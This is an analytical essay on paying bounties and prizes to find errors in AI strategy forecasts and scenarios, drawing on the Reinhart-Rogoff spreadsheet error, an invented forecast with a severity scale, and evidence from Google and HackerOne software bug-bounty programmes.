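# Using bounties and prizes to find errors in AI strategy analysis

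## What AI strategy analysis is and how it is checked now

AI strategy analysis is research on how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will develop, what risks it brings and what to do about it. Funders use it to choose projects, companies to plan their safety work, and governments to decide what to regulate and when. 80,000 Hours' *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* uses the shorter term "AI strategy" for the study of big-picture policy questions, such as whether AI should be narrowly or widely distributed.

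Much AI strategy analysis is about events that have not happened yet, so people can act on a mistake for years before anything exposes it. One remedy is to offer money to whoever finds mistakes, as software companies do for security flaws. How well this works for forecasts and arguments is less clear and depends on what the analysis looks like and who checks it today.

### What the field produces

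A timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach some level of ability. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep the best human team in the world without AI. The forecast starts from an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR thinks that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so the forecast depends heavily on an uncertain estimate. A prediction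 like this one, on which a large decision depends, is a strategic forecast.

A scenario describes one way the future could go but is not a prediction. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter" in which progress stalls to an intelligence explosion in which AI speeds up its own development. Policymakers can test a planned law against each scenario to see where it would fail.

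A risk argument explains why some development would cause harm. According to Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable and will lead to human extinction. A critic could accept the loss of control and still dispute the extinction. A safety argument is a structured argument, with evidence, that an AI system or plan is safe enough. A safety case is a safety argument written out in full for one system.

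A policy proposal recommends a course of action. For example, the variables that the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used to build its scenarios include a proposal that at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt a binding agreement not to develop AI models above a set threshold, except perhaps in designated international companies. CFG reasons that without a global framework, any single actor can push ahead regardless of the risk to everyone else. A critic would probably first question the assumption that the signatories could detect cheating.

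The same people often produce both forecasts and policy advice, so an error in a group's forecast can easily carry over into its advice. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), for example, write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast came out late partly because they were finishing a long policy plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and a post on domestic regulation.

### How one scenario project checked its work

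CFG published its method in unusual detail, so readers can see what outside review caught and what it missed. The team chose nine yes-or-no variables, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether anyone can download powerful models. These give 2⁹ = 512 possible worlds. The team removed combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to decisions, grouped the rest into ten narratives, and wrote a year-by-year draft of each.

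CFG began inviting outside experts in July and August 2024. They came from academia, civil society and government. CFG left out people with direct industry ties to keep out commercial interests. The experts received a first draft in September and joined feedback sessions in November. Some who had missed the sessions sent comments or held calls between January and April 2025. CFG asked the experts whether the scenarios were plausible, what was missing and how well the drafts represented the key actors. It also asked specialists about their own fields, such as biological weapons. The staff then gathered the comments in internal notes, grouped them and drew up a list of changes.

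CFG had assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict between states. Some of the feedback described a long, polarised stand-off instead, so CFG wrote both endings.

Some mistakes still got through. CFG first defines a "narrow" American lead over China as less than one year. Later, when explaining why it excluded worlds that combine a narrow lead with a clear front-runner, it defines the same variable as a lead of at least one year. Another rule is meant to remove worlds in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, but the values printed beside it (open models yes, sufficient guardrails no) describe the worlds with misuse, which CFG wanted to keep. The text gives the number of experts as 20, but the appendix lists 18.

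These slips may not have changed the five futures. The staff selected and rewrote the futures largely by judgement, and the slips may exist only in the write-up. But when CFG asks an expert whether a story is plausible, the expert has no particular reason to recompute the filter that produced it.

### Forums, peer review and speed

Other work is checked after publication. LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, host fast and detailed debates that journals rarely offer, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. But *An Alignment Journal*, the plan for a new research journal on making AI systems act as intended, argues that feedback on forum posts and preprints is extremely uneven, and that little except the most popular work receives deep expert review.

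Formal peer review is rarer because it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time in this field. Peer review is also an unreliable filter. When experimenters planted errors in manuscripts, reviewers missed most of them.

Governments consult more widely but work under the same time pressure. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) spoke to more than 70 experts for its 2023 scenarios and a companion paper on risks. Even so, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* lists among its limitations that the scenarios were "developed and reviewed swiftly". People across government used them widely, without waiting for a slower review, before GO-Science produced a successor set, *AI Scenarios 2030*.

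### Why errors survive

Checking an analysis takes far longer than reading it, and most readers don't check. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a team that would repeat published AI safety experiments, observes that nobody systematically verifies the field's empirical papers. The plan argues that expecting outsiders to engage closely enough to confirm a finding is unrealistic, and that expecting a researcher with 50 papers to answer every criticism of them is unfair. Many of those technical papers come with code that a checker can run. Strategy analysis is probably harder to check, because many of its premises exist only as prose.

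One commenter on that plan reasonably objected that once a result is important enough, people will criticize it without being prompted, as they did with METR's well-known graph of the length of tasks AI can complete. The author replied that by then a lot of other research may already depend on the result.

When experts do check an analysis, they often come from the same research community as its author. Roytburg and Miller mapped who wrote papers with whom across 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with other safety specialists. Co-authorship is only a rough stand-in for shared opinions, and conference papers are not strategy reports, but CFG's list of experts looks similar. It includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose scenario AI 2027 was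 a source of CFG's upper bounds for computing power. It also includes a researcher from Epoch AI, the source of another such bound, and three of CFG's own senior fellows. These people know the subject very well, which is a good reason to ask them, but they are poorly placed to doubt a number that came from their own organisation.

A longer list of reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress, as did the public and, by a smaller margin, AI experts. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it. Anyone who had averaged the predictions of superforecasters, experts and the public would have confidently expected too little progress.

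Events expose the errors in some forecasts, but late. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave the scenario its first grades in February 2026, ten months after it came out. Some claims may never be tested. The prediction of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no deliberate slowdown, so if governments impose one, nobody will learn whether it was right. A treaty proposal is even harder to test, because we can observe what happens with the treaty or without it, but not both.

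Readers can find many flaws, though, as soon as an analysis is published. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that their earlier method had "huge weaknesses". It used the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete to predict when AI would replace a company's software engineers, but it was unclear what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be. A careful reader could have raised that problem when the method was published.

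Careful readers have little to gain from checking AI strategy analysis. Experts generally earn nothing for informal review, according to *An Alignment Journal*, whose planners therefore intend to pay reviewers, most likely $500 to $2,000 a paper. Criticism can also be awkward in a field this small. Transformer describes a field in which researchers, funders and company staff share offices and friends, and in which a single philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, has put in more than $205 million since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main backer. In their November post, Lifland and colleagues conceded that their modelling might contain errors and said they would love to be corrected. The invitation is sincere, but a reader who accepted it would be doing several days of unpaid work.

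### A spreadsheet that reached parliament first

Politicians can rely on an analysis before anyone has checked it, as a well-documented case in economics shows. In January 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff presented "Growth in a Time of Debt". It reported that 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009 grew by an average of roughly 3% to 4% a year when public debt was below 90% of national output, and by −0.1% when it was above 90%. Governments were arguing about spending cuts at the time, and politicians began using the figure. Paul Ryan's budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2013, cited the paper as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth. George Osborne, the British chancellor, and Olli Rehn of the European Commission cited the work often.

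Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, chose the paper for a class replication exercise but could not reproduce the result. He recalls in the BBC's *Reinhart, Rogoff... and Herndon* that he assumed the mistake was his own, and his professors assumed so too. The data that Reinhart and Rogoff had put online did not show which years and methods they had used, but in April 2013 they sent him their working spreadsheet. A formula for the average stopped at row 44 instead of row 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

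*Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) puts the correct average at +2.2%. The formula error explains little of the difference, since on its own it lowers the average only to 1.9%. The rest comes from missing years for three countries and, above all, from how those omissions combined with the weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff gave every country equal weight, so a single bad year in New Zealand (−7.6%) counted as much as 19 years in Britain at 2.4%. They accepted the formula error but denied that it affected their central message. The weighting is a matter of judgement and has some justification, as Herndon and colleagues partly concede, because 19 successive years in one country are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

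It is hard to say how much damage the paper did. Governments had other reasons to cut spending, and the economist Daniel Hamermesh told the BBC that he did not think it had destroyed jobs, only that it had given policy an intellectual rationalisation. The formula error came to light through a piece of homework, even though the finding was very prominent, with more than 500 publications citing it in three years.

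### Three ways to pay for errors

A bounty is a payment promised in advance to anyone who reports a specified kind of error. A prize contest awards a fixed sum to the best entries submitted by a deadline. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the field's habits, lists prize competitions among its core practices, along with forums, forecasting and research papers. An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by people who disagree but have agreed beforehand on what would count as evidence.

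A bounty for calculation errors in Reinhart and Rogoff's paper would have paid Herndon for noticing the omitted rows, assuming he could get the file. In a contest for the best critique of the paper, an essay on the New Zealand problem might well have beaten him. The dispute over weighting is better suited to an adversarial collaboration, in which both sides would have had to agree on a weighting rule before seeing how it affected the average.

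The sponsor is whoever pays for the search for errors, often the author of the analysis or someone about to act on it. A checker is anyone who looks for errors in return for a possible payment. Under a bounty or in a contest, a checker can work for a week and earn nothing.

Bounties come from software, where Netscape started paying for reports of flaws in its web browser in 1995. Prize contests are much older. In 1714, for example, the British Parliament offered a reward for a way to find longitude at sea. Adversarial collaboration comes from psychology, where Daniel Kahneman popularised the name and the practice as an alternative to rival researchers trading hostile replies in journals.

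## Deciding which errors are worth paying for

Before offering any money, a sponsor has to write down what counts as an error. Once a report arrives, the sponsor has a reason to define errors narrowly, to save money and avoid embarrassment, and the checker has a reason to define them broadly. If Reinhart and Rogoff had promised a reward for "important errors" without defining the term, they and Herndon would have argued about whether the formula error was important.

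### Five kinds of error

A wrong fact is a statement that does not match the record. The journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* compared how much water a proposed Google data centre in Chile could use with how much the residents of Cerrillos, the surrounding community, used. After a reader questioned the figure, Hao (2025) found that a government document had labelled cubic metres as litres, which made the comparison wrong by a factor of 1,000. With the correct units, the data centre could use about 1.05 times as much water as the 88,000 residents.

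In a calculation or code error, the inputs are right but the processing is wrong. METR estimates a "time horizon" for each AI model, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. It does this by fitting a curve of success against task length. Until March 2026, a penalty in the code made the curves slightly too flat. Fixing this lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

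An invalid inference draws a conclusion that does not follow from its premises, which may be true. For example, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at around 4 hours 49 minutes. A time horizon measures how much human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. METR warned that it is not the length of time the AI can work independently, and the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. An analyst who concludes from the correct figure that a company can leave the model alone for five hours is making an invalid inference.

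An unsupported modelling choice is an assumption that affects the conclusion and that the analyst has no good reason to prefer over the alternatives. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether AI that does AI research could set off an intelligence explosion without extra computing power. The answer depends largely on whether more research labour can make up for scarce computing power. Whitfill and Wu fitted two models to the same 27 data points from four AI companies. The first uses total research computing power and gives a substitution parameter of 2.58. A value above 1 means labour can make up for computing power, so an explosion is plausible. The second uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of the largest AI models. It gives −0.10, effectively zero, so a shortage of computing power would probably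 stop the explosion. Whitfill and Wu published both results and said it was not obvious which model was correct, so a forecaster who quoted only the 2.58 would be making an unsupported choice.

An omitted consideration is something relevant that the analysis leaves out. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test. The designers predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the decay of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Some omissions are impossible for any checker to find. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years without allowing for radioactive heating, which nobody knew about at the time.

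Papers often state their own limitations, and a sponsor shouldn't pay anyone for pointing these out. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model that shows when AI labour can replace human labour in research, and states that the model does not cover the conditions under which a shortage of computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion. But if a forecaster relies on the model and forgets this limitation, that error is worth reporting.

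### Why modelling choices and omissions matter most

In strategy work, the errors that are easiest to prove are often the least important. METR's coding mistake changed its estimates by up to 20%, which was well inside the error bars. Likewise, the formula error was the easiest of Reinhart and Rogoff's problems to prove, but it had little effect on their average. Strategy analysts have little data, so their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions. When METR tried other reasonable curves for Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Using only the tasks that METR keeps private cut the model's 50% horizon from almost 12 hours to just over 7. In Whitfill and Wu's paper, the choice of model reverses the conclusion.

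AI systems can also find many of the simpler errors for almost nothing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, seeded ten psychology papers with 100 errors and ran eleven AI systems or configurations on them. The best caught 71, and together they caught 93. The frontier models cost about four cents per error caught. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a careful reviewer should have asked about. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that all measures and exclusions were reported, and no system noticed.

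These models were from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better. Either way, a sponsor should run several AI systems over an analysis before offering a bounty, and pay people only for errors the systems miss. Someone will still have to check the systems' comments, because Litvak did not measure false alarms and the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers.

Modelling choices and omissions are also the hardest errors to judge. Anyone can settle which units are right in Cerrillos by checking the water records. But some critics also told Hao that Google's figure of 169 litres a second was the most the data centre could draw, and that the comparison should use a lower number. Hao kept the figure because there is no agreed discount. A discount of 5% would put the data centre's water use below the residents', and no document shows whether 5% is right. Omissions are harder still,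 because every analysis leaves things out. A judge has to work out how much the missing consideration would have changed the result, which can mean redoing the analysis.

Judges disagree about importance even when they agree that something is wrong. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in published AI papers. In a sample of 60 papers, human reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged. Of those 263, the AI rated 76 as substantive, meaning roughly that they could change a result or mislead a reader, and the humans rated 86 as substantive. They agreed on 62 of the 100 mistakes that at least one side rated as substantive.

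### What a flat fee buys

If a sponsor pays $100 for every error, a checker who spots a typo every ten minutes earns $600 an hour, while one who spends 20 hours showing that a forecast depends on an arbitrary curve earns $5 an hour. These numbers are made up, but economists have studied the general problem.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides effort between two tasks. The employer can measure only the second, but the job is worthless if the worker ignores the first. How tired the worker gets depends only on total effort, and the worker will do a certain amount without a bonus. The employer pays αx + β, where x is measured output, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed wage.

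If α is above zero, the worker earns money only for time spent on the measurable task, so they put all their time into it and the employer gets nothing of value. If α is zero, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will split the time as the employer asks. The best bonus is therefore zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a home builder whose client can measure whether the work finishes on time but not attention to detail.

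The result is this extreme because the model assumes the job is worthless without the first task. Under milder assumptions, the employer should pay a small bonus for the measurable task, especially if the two tasks compete for the worker's time. An open bounty also differs from a job because strangers won't spend a week on a forecast with no prospect of payment. But a sponsor can hire reviewers for a fixed fee and add a bonus for the errors they find. ERROR, a University of Bern programme that pays experts to check published papers, does this and gives bigger bonuses for bigger errors, according to Dementia Researcher.

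Flat rewards have failed in this way. Hacktoberfest, an annual event that the cloud company DigitalOcean runs to encourage work on open-source software, used to offer a T-shirt to anyone who submitted four proposed changes ("pull requests") in October. An email at the Fluid Project, an open-source group, warned that people could easily game the offer with insignificant changes. InfoQ (2020) reported a complaint from a maintainer who, with colleagues, had closed 11 spam requests on one repository that day. Each request sent notifications to the repository's 485 watchers. The organisers later began banning people who submitted several spam requests and put less emphasis on the T-shirt, according to *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest*.

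A sponsor of strategy analysis can collect reports of typos through an ordinary feedback form without paying for them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work also suggests splitting the job, with one worker doing the tasks that are easy to measure and another doing the rest. For example, AI systems and a proofreader could check facts and code while specialists on a fixed fee examine the assumptions.

### From key premises to a severity scale

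The sponsor first writes down the conclusion and the decision that depends on it. The sponsor then lists the key premises, which are those that would change the conclusion or the decision if they were false. For each premise, the sponsor states in advance what finding would overturn it.

In an invented example, a forecaster predicts that AI will be able to do AI research without people by October 2029. A funder plans to spend $5 million on emergency preparedness if the predicted date is before 2030, and on training researchers otherwise. The forecaster starts at the end of 2026 with AI able to do tasks that take a person 20 hours, and assumes that it must reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year. That hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, which take 33 months at five months each.

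| Key premise | Finding that would overturn it |
|---|---|
| At the end of 2026, AI succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 20 hours | The true length is 12 hours or less |
| This length doubles every five months | It doubles every five and a half months or more slowly |
| AI that can do 2,000-hour tasks can do AI research without people | AI that can do such tasks still needs people to choose what to work on |
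| Computing power will not hold progress back | Progress at AI companies slows when their computing power grows more slowly |

Writing the list is useful in itself because it shows how fragile the forecast is. A doubling time only two weeks longer would reverse the funder's decision. METR's error bars often span a factor of two in each direction, so the true starting length could easily be below 12 hours.

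The severity scale then depends on how much a correction changes the conclusion.

| Level | Effect of the correction | Example from the invented forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trivial fix | Every conclusion stays as it was | A misspelt name |
| 2. Moderate error | A number in the conclusion changes, but the key premises and the decision stand | The starting length is 18 hours, which delays the date by about three weeks |
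| 3. Serious error: a key premise lacks support | The conclusion may be true, but the analysis no longer gives good reason to believe it | Equally good curves give doubling times from four to seven months |
| 4. Serious error: a key premise is false | The conclusion changes enough to reverse the decision | A bug hid a doubling time of six months, so the date moves to spring 2030 |

An error's type does not determine its level. A code error can be at any level, and an omission can be serious even if the conclusion holds. Ord and colleagues describe such an omission at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Its safety report relied partly on the fact that the Earth, the Moon and the stars have survived similar natural collisions. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this survival is weaker evidence than it looks,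 because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to observe it. They repaired the argument and still found the risk to be tiny. The omission was a level 3 error on this scale.

Other programmes also tie severity to consequences. ERROR describes a major error as one that affects a core conclusion, according to a post about *The ERROR project*, and Google sets its rewards for software flaws in tiers. Sponsors should also let checkers submit several errors together and rate their combined effect, because errors that look small on their own can add up, as they did in Reinhart and Rogoff's paper.

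### What a serious error is worth

The value of finding an error depends on what the sponsor would do differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that the forecast contains a flaw that would reverse the funder's decision, and that the $5 million would then go to uses worth 30% more. The search is worth at most

0.10 × $5,000,000 × 0.30 = $150,000.

This ceiling covers the whole cost of the search, including fees, expected payouts and staff time for triage (sorting and rating the reports). It assumes that the checkers are certain to find the flaw if there is one. If they would find it only half the time, the ceiling falls to $75,000, and $20,000 of triage would leave $55,000 for the checkers. A funder who would spend the money the same way whatever the checkers found should pay nothing.

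The funder pays a bounty only if a checker proves a flaw, so the promised sum could in principle be higher. A proven flaw is worth $1.5 million to this funder, and a bounty of that size would cost $150,000 on average, because the funder would pay it one time in ten. But the checker would then get the whole gain, so a sensible offer is far lower.

The probability of a flaw is the hardest input to estimate. Bianchi and colleagues' AI checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where they had appeared, but their definition includes mistakes that merely confuse readers. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received the scrutiny that top journals do. This is a lower bound on the share of flawed papers, since many are never retracted. Probabilities of 0.1% and 36% would put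 the ceiling at $1,500 and $540,000 respectively. A figure near the bottom of that range would be hard to defend for a forecast with several untested premises.

The calculation changes for a safety argument that puts the chance of a catastrophe very low. Ord and colleagues write the true probability of a catastrophe X as

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the chance that its argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. When so much of the risk depends on whether the argument holds, the sponsor should base the ceiling on the harm that finding a flaw could prevent, which may be far larger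 than the project's budget.

### Errors in the framing

A list of key premises can miss an error in how the sponsor posed the question. A critic of the invented forecast might say that the date hardly matters, because AI that still needs people can already help attackers, so the funder should pay for preparedness now. This objection contradicts none of the four premises, so the critic would earn nothing under a strict reading of the rules.

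A sponsor can set aside part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for an open category in which the judge could reward any criticism that would have led the sponsor to ask a different question or make a different decision. But checkers cannot predict which criticisms will earn money, so fewer will try, and a sponsor who chose the framing is badly placed to judge criticism of it. An outside judge who publishes reasons would help with both problems.

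Another option is to pay for any argument that changes the conclusion. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that has since closed, offered prizes for arguments that moved its probability estimates past set thresholds, so critics could attack any part of its reasoning.

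## Setting the payment for each error: evidence from software bug bounties

The value of finding an error sets the most a sponsor should pay for it, but not how much it takes to persuade someone to look. The best evidence on the amount needed comes from the bounties software companies pay for security flaws. In 2024 Google more than tripled its top reward, and its researchers measured what changed.

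### How a software bug bounty works

A company first publishes a reward table and the scope, meaning the products that outsiders may probe and the kinds of flaw it will accept. In its May 2024 table, Google offered up to $31,337 for a flaw that let an attacker run commands on its servers through an ordinary Google application, and $100 for a minor flaw in a low-priority product that it had acquired. People in the industry call the checkers bug hunters, or just hunters.

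The hunter writes a report that explains the flaw and how to reproduce it. Google's security engineers triage the report, which can take a couple of weeks, and a panel then sets the reward, usually within two or three more weeks. The panel can pay extra for a good report and less for a flaw that attackers would struggle to use. Most reports earn no reward, for example because the product is working as intended or the risk is too small to fix.

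When two hunters find the same flaw, the company pays only the first. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, point out that slow repairs make this worse, because a second hunter can do days of unpaid work on a flaw that has been reported but not fixed.

Some large companies run their own programmes. Many others use a platform such as HackerOne, where they can open the programme to everyone or invite selected hunters. Public programmes there engage 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones on average, but receive roughly ten times as many invalid reports.

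### What happened when Google raised its rewards

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010, with 50% more available for an exceptionally good report. It had barely changed the programme's rewards since 2013. In TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards*, Google engineers Sam Erb and Krzysztof Kotowicz explain that the company's systems had become more secure, so hunters needed much longer to find bugs. Rewards for the least important products mostly stayed the same, though a few rose from $100 to $200.

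Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied the effect in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. All six, including Kotowicz, had posts at Google, which gave them data that outsiders could not get and some stake in the result. They counted 957 distinct security flaws that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024, leaving out flaws from grants and special events. For comparison, they used 367 flaws that 199 people reported to two other Google programmes, one for abuse of Google's services and one for open-source software, whose reward tables had changed little since 2022.

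The researchers then calculated the elasticity, which is the percentage change in flaws reported divided by the percentage change in pay. They measured pay as the average amount Google paid per flaw, because the published table gives only maximum rewards.

| Kind of flaw | Flaws per month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
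| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptional reports | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Top tier | about 0.3 → about 3.3 | up about 125% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

Severity describes what an attacker could do with the flaw, while the tier describes which product it is in. The top tier covers products where a flaw would have global impact. The approximate figures in its row are calculated from the shares and totals that Wang and colleagues published.

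Across the whole programme, an elasticity of 0.21 means that doubling the pay brings in about a fifth more flaws. Each extra flaw is expensive because the higher rewards also go to hunters who would have reported anyway. Google's monthly bill rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000 for 13 more flaws a month, or roughly $11,500 for each extra one, more than seven times the old average payment. An extra exceptional report cost about $16,800, only a little over three times the old average for such reports.

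The top-tier elasticity is large but imprecise. Hunters had been finding about one such flaw every three months, so the "before" figure is based on only about six flaws, and one or two more would have changed the elasticity a lot. Still, even the bottom of the interval, 2.20, is far above the elasticity for flaws in general. The interval for exceptional reports runs from a weak response to a very strong one, so it is less helpful.

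### How far the rewards caused the rise

A simple comparison of averages cannot rule out that reports were already rising before July. So Wang and colleagues also fitted one straight line to the monthly counts before the change and another to the counts after it, and estimated the jump between the two lines in July. The estimated jump for all flaws together was 10 a month, but the interval ran from −8 to 28, so there may have been no jump. The estimate for the top tier was 2.3 a month, and a result that large would be unlikely if nothing had changed (p = 0.03). The evidence for a jump in exceptional reports was borderline (p = 0.07), and the jump in severe flaws could easily have been chance (p = 0.42). The two comparison programmes showed no significant change in any kind of flaw.

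A second company-wide event makes the results harder to interpret. In October 2024 Google split off a separate programme for its cloud products, with similar rewards and its own publicity. Cloud products had supplied about 40% of the flaws. When the team excluded all cloud flaws, the overall rise disappeared, but the rise in top-tier flaws and exceptional reports remained. A large grant in December 2024 had also drawn some of the best bug hunters away from the main programme, which may have hidden part of the effect.

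The elasticities have their own weaknesses. The average payment in the comparison programmes rose by 76% although their reward tables had not changed, so average pay also depends on the mix of flaws and the panel's judgement. Google changed its product classes when it raised the rewards, so some of the top-tier increase could come from how reviewers labelled flaws. It also introduced a bonus for exceptional reports, which may have led hunters to write up the same flaws more carefully. Wang and colleagues note that they could not check every rival programme or the brokers who buy flaws for use in attacks.

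The main analysis stops at the end of 2024 because hunters then began using AI tools widely and other companies raised their rewards. An appendix follows the counts to September 2025. Total flaws kept rising, but they also rose in the comparison programmes, partly because Google had added AI products to one of them. Top-tier flaws and exceptional reports seemed to decline later in 2025, perhaps because hunters had already found the ones within reach. If so, part of the 2024 jump was a one-time gain, and a sponsor should not expect a higher reward to produce as many finds every year.

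### Who responded

The number of newcomers to Google's programme each month hardly changed after the rise in payments, and most newcomers still never found a valid flaw. Some of the extra top-tier flaws came from people who had reported to the programme before. The share of flaws in the middle tier roughly halved over the same period, which suggests that some hunters had switched targets. The rest of the extra top-tier flaws came from a small group of newcomers who did much better in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of the most productive newcomers had moved over from another Google programme.

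Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of hunter. Professional hunters rely on the work for much of their income and go where the pay is better. Incidental hunters come across a flaw while using a product, or look for flaws as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing the report worthwhile, but a bigger reward won't lead them to find more flaws. Most participants are incidental, so the average response to bigger rewards is weak even though a few people respond strongly.

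The data fit this account but do not prove it, because Google does not know what its hunters do elsewhere. The strong newcomers may have been more skilled than earlier ones, or worked harder for the higher pay, or left another company's programme. Google would gain equally in each case, but software security overall would improve less in the third, because another company would have lost a good hunter.

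### The same weak average on HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng had earlier estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for the typical programme on HackerOne, using more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020. Their model relates the number of valid reports a programme receives in a month to the logarithm of its average bounty, and to the company's revenue, industry and fame and the programme's age. The coefficient on the log bounty is between 0.68 and 0.79 in the main versions of the model, so doubling the bounty is associated with about half an extra report a month (0.7 × ln 2 ≈ 0.5). The typical programme receives four reports a month.

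This estimate is weaker causal evidence than Google's. Sridhar and Ng used statistical techniques to isolate the effects of new programmes and of repair times, but they used the bounties companies had set without a similar correction. They also had no measure of how severe the flaws were. A company with harder targets may pay more and still receive fewer reports, so they think their figure is probably too low. Ng worked for HackerOne, which benefits from the conclusion that companies with small budgets can run successful bounties. Still, two quite different methods gave an average response close to 0.2.

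HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners care least about the size of the bounty, because they want exposure, and that the best hunters care more. Google's later results support this. The best hunters also matter most, since the top 7% on HackerOne submitted nearly 40% of the valid flaws.

A low elasticity does not show that hunters are indifferent to money, since a hunter who already reports every flaw they notice may want the money badly and still have nothing more to send in when the reward doubles. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) argues that a low elasticity identifies reputation as the part of a hunter's reward that matters. But when Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 159 hunters to rate the benefits of the work in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, money came first, learning second and enjoyment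 third, while reputation came second to last, ahead only of gifts such as T-shirts.

Other surveys rank the motives differently. In a 2019 HackerOne survey, about 40% of respondents said they took part to learn and build a career, and only 14% said they did it for money. *Making Markets for Information Security* (2022), which cites the survey, warns that the sample was not representative.

In interviews by Akgul and colleagues, three hunters who specialised in serious flaws cared mainly about the top rewards. Three others cared mainly about the low and middle rewards because they did not expect to find anything critical. Raising only the top rewards would therefore appeal to the first group but not the second. Seven interviewees said the reward table was a poor guide to their income, which depended more on how many flaws they could expect to find. In the larger survey, the scope of a programme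 mattered more than its rewards when hunters chose where to work.

### Why hunters leave old programmes

Hunters also respond to how new a programme is. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of launch and then declined in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. Under this formula, the discovery rate falls to about 40% of the first week's rate by the tenth week and about 20% after a year.

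The individual hunter's expected payoff explains the decline. Within one programme, the chance of reaching a k-th flaw falls as k^−1.85, while the hunter's total reward grows only as k^1.40. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so it falls as k^−0.45, and at the tenth flaw it is about a third of what it was at the first. Across all programmes together, the same calculation gives a payoff that grows slowly, as k^0.19. A sensible hunter therefore takes the flaws that suit their skills and moves to another programme, even though later flaws in the first one pay more.

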